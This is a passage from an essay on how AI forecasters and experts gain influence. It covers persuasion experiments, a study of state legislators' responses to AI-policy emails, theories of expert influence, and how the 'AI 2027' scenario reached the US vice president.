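Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who disliked advisers who said they were "not sure" but did not dislike numerical probabilities or ranges. When choosing between two advisers, they tended to prefer the one who gave uncertain advice to the one who gave certain advice. Forecasters may therefore not have to fake certainty, and audiences may respond well to "I estimate a 40% chance within eight years" if the speaker says it firmly. However, participants who have to make a forecast need probabilities more than a television audience does.

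A speaker's affiliation can also affect whether people believe them. In an experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), a convicted criminal was more persuasive when he argued for giving prosecutors more power than when he argued for giving them less, because the first position went against his own interest. Company heads who warn that their own products are dangerous may gain credibility in the same way. Some critics argue that such warnings serve the companies by making their products sound powerful. If so, audiences are mistaken in giving company heads credit for speaking against their own interest.

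These experiments used stocks, trials and similar subjects, so applying their results to AI forecasts is an inference. AGI forecasts resemble the condition in which Sah and colleagues gave no feedback, so a forecaster's confidence probably matters more than their track record.

### What catches a legislator's attention

Politicians have staff and access to specialists, so they may respond differently from participants in a psychology experiment. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested American state legislators. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 legislative offices about AI policy in late 2021 and invited them to an online seminar. They randomly assigned each office one of six versions of the email.

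Some versions of the email told a story, others offered facts and a fact sheet, and the rest only described the think tank. Each version emphasised either economic and international competition or ethics and social effects. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives the false arrest of Robert Williams, caused by faulty facial recognition, as an example of a story. Schiff and Schiff then measured who clicked on the links, registered for the seminar or attended it.

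Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the plain description, and stories by 34%. Schiff and Schiff concluded that stories were as effective as expert information. The two themes also did equally well, regardless of party.

The percentages are relative, and the absolute difference between them is tiny. If 5% of offices responded to the plain description, about 6.4% would have responded to the expert information and 6.7% to the stories. With roughly 2,400 offices per approach, the 95% interval for the gap between stories and expert information would extend about 1.4 percentage points either way. On those assumptions, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage for either approach.

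The experiment measured attention through clicks on a link, which don't show whether legislators believed a forecast or would vote for a law. Because the sender was the same think tank each time, the experiment also can't show whether legislators prefer a speaker with a good record. Offering facts gave the think tank no clear advantage over telling a story in getting legislators' attention. Legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI laws were the most responsive, which suggests that whoever reaches an inexperienced legislature first has an unusual opportunity. Legislators also responded more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, so the legislatures most in need of information were harder to reach.

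Evidence from other subjects is more encouraging for experts. In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 members of a southern state legislature in person, on behalf of a caucus of legislators. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and picked four at random for each member, so he could compare members' positions on bills he had and hadn't explained to them. The interview presents the results as an optimistic account of how lawmakers use information. But the briefings came from a source inside the legislature and explained bills already on the agenda, advantages that an outsider with a prediction about 2030 doesn't have.

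### Three accounts of influence

Political scientists have proposed several explanations of how experts come to shape policy, and they differ on how much being right should matter.

Peter Haas (1992) described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject. Their members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Governments turn to them when a problem is technical and uncertain. In Haas's best-known example, the cleanup of the Mediterranean, marine scientists who advised and worked in several governments helped rival countries agree on pollution controls. Accuracy matters indirectly in this account. Members check one another's work, and officials trust the community because its experts agree.

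John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives more weight to timing. Kingdon argues that problems, proposed solutions and political moods develop largely separately. Occasionally a crisis or an election opens a "policy window", when the three can come together. "Policy entrepreneurs" are people who put time, money and reputation into a proposal and are ready when the window opens. Kingdon attributes their success to a claim to be heard, political connections or negotiating skill, and above all persistence. The claim to be heard can rest on expertise, on speaking for a group or on holding an important office. A record of accurate forecasts might strengthen a claim based on expertise, but an entrepreneur can succeed without one.

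Daniel Drezner's *The Ideas Industry* (2017) contrasts public intellectuals, who know about many subjects and criticise other people's ideas, with thought leaders, who have one big idea and promote it. Drezner links them to Tetlock's foxes and hedgehogs. He argues that falling trust in authority, political polarisation and growing inequality have helped thought leaders. Wealthy patrons, for example, tend to prefer optimists with a bold plan to sceptics who find fault with it. If Drezner is right, the market for ideas rewards a style of thinking that was associated with poor forecasts on Tetlock's panel.

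These accounts are compatible. AI researchers who worry about catastrophe have some features of an epistemic community, since they share a policy goal and many beliefs about causes. But AI researchers as a whole disagree about how fast AI will advance and how dangerous it is, so a government can't simply adopt a consensus view as it might for ozone depletion. When experts disagree, officials have to choose among them, which gives entrepreneurs and thought leaders more opportunity to influence policy.

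### How "AI 2027" reached the vice president

The scenario *AI 2027* reached the White House less than two months after it was published online. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was already in the news for leaving OpenAI. In 2024 he had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. He was speaking against his own interest, which gave reporters a reason to trust him that was unrelated to forecasting.

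Past accuracy did play a part when the scenario was published. Its website introduced Kokotajlo as someone whose earlier AI predictions, in *What 2026 Looks Like*, had held up well, and his co-author Eli Lifland as the top-ranked forecaster on a RAND forecasting platform. *The New York Times* also mentioned Lifland's record when it covered the scenario on the day of its release, 3 April 2025. Most AI forecasters receive less attention for their accuracy.

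However, accuracy probably did not drive the coverage. Lifland had the stronger record of scored forecasts, but journalists and podcasters concentrated on Kokotajlo, who had the OpenAI story, and on Scott Alexander, who already had a large readership. Other forecasters with excellent scores have published estimates about AI and received far less attention. The team's records probably gave credibility to a story that was already gripping.

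The scenario's form also helped. It tells a month-by-month story with an imaginary AI company, a Chinese rival and two endings, in one of which AI kills nearly everyone. Few readers will have heard of it because of the probability distributions in its supporting documents. A dramatised video that 80,000 Hours released in July 2025 drew millions of views. This reception fits Schiff and Schiff's finding that stories are about as effective as facts, though the stories in their study were only a few lines in an email.

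Experts were divided from the start. Bengio recommended the scenario because it could help people notice important questions, though he noted that nobody can know the future. In the *Times* article, Ali Farhadi, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, said that the forecast did not seem grounded in scientific evidence. That June, a physicist who blogs as "titotal" published a long critique of the model behind the dates. Among other objections, titotal wrote that part of the model assumed a growth curve that reaches infinity within a few years almost regardless of where it starts. The team accepted some criticisms and revised the model.

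By then the scenario had reached the top of the US government. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *Times* columnist Ross Douthat, who had recently interviewed Kokotajlo, that he had read the scenario. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. So he had understood the scenario's central dilemma, but there is no sign that he had compared the authors' records with anyone else's. Detailed checks of the model came a month later.

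Reading the scenario did not lead the administration to slow AI down. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan called for faster construction of data centres and fewer regulations. Kingdon's account explains this best. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had made a problem vivid, but they had not tied the scenario to a particular bill, and they said that even the happier ending was not a recommendation. The political mood favoured competition with China, which the scenario could also be read as supporting.

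Drezner's account describes the reception of *AI 2027* better than it describes the authors. The media treated the report as a thought leader's one big idea, with a date in its title. But the team behaved more like a fox: it gave probabilities, published critics' corrections and later graded its own predictions, finding that events were running behind them. The epistemic-community account fits least well at the point of publication. Although the team had consulted more than a hundred people and run about 25 simulation exercises, the experts who read the result disagreed about both its methods and its dates.

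Kokotajlo has since become one of the experts whom mainstream policy researchers consult. Sarma and colleagues thank him for feedback on their RAND report for policymakers, along with Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who argues that AI will spread slowly, like earlier technologies. An organisation that consults both men gets a range of views without having to decide which of them forecasts better.

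### Whether leading voices need to forecast well

Prediction isn't the job of many leading voices, which is a good defence against the complaint that nobody checks their predictions. The German newspapers quoted the novelist John Grisham and Ramona Pop, the head of a consumer organisation, in their coverage of language models. Readers might want to know what Grisham thinks AI companies owe writers, or what protection Pop thinks consumers should have, and those views are no less valuable if the speaker is wrong about when AGI will arrive.

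The same is true of knowledge about the present. A regulator who wants to know how a company tests its models should ask someone who runs the tests, even if that person's forecasts are poor. Most legislators are new to AI, so a witness who can explain how a language model works may help them more than a superforecaster who can't.

Sarma and colleagues extend the defence to forecasts, recommending that planners treat forecasts of AGI as scenarios to prepare for rather than as estimates to build a plan around. Military planners decide how to respond to a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues also point out that two people can accept the same forecast and still choose different policies because they value security and innovation differently. On this view, a vice president could benefit from reading *AI 2027* even if its dates were wrong.

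Whether this defence holds depends on the decision. Suppose that preparing for AGI by 2030 costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm if AGI arrived by then. Preparation is worthwhile if the chance is above 5%. A government that hears 20% from one forecaster and 60% from another doesn't need to know which is more accurate, because it should prepare in either case. But in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 1% and AI specialists put it at 9%. Only the second estimate would justify preparing, so the government would have to decide whom to believe.

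Speakers also move between discussing their own subject and forecasting. A company head invited to describe today's models will often be asked about the models of 2030, and a philosopher invited to discuss fairness may start from the assumption that most jobs will soon disappear. Audiences get little help in telling the forecasts from the rest. Barakat found that *The New York Times* described people from technology companies simply as "AI experts", while one article called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Readers can't learn from either label whether the expert has ever made a forecast that someone checked.
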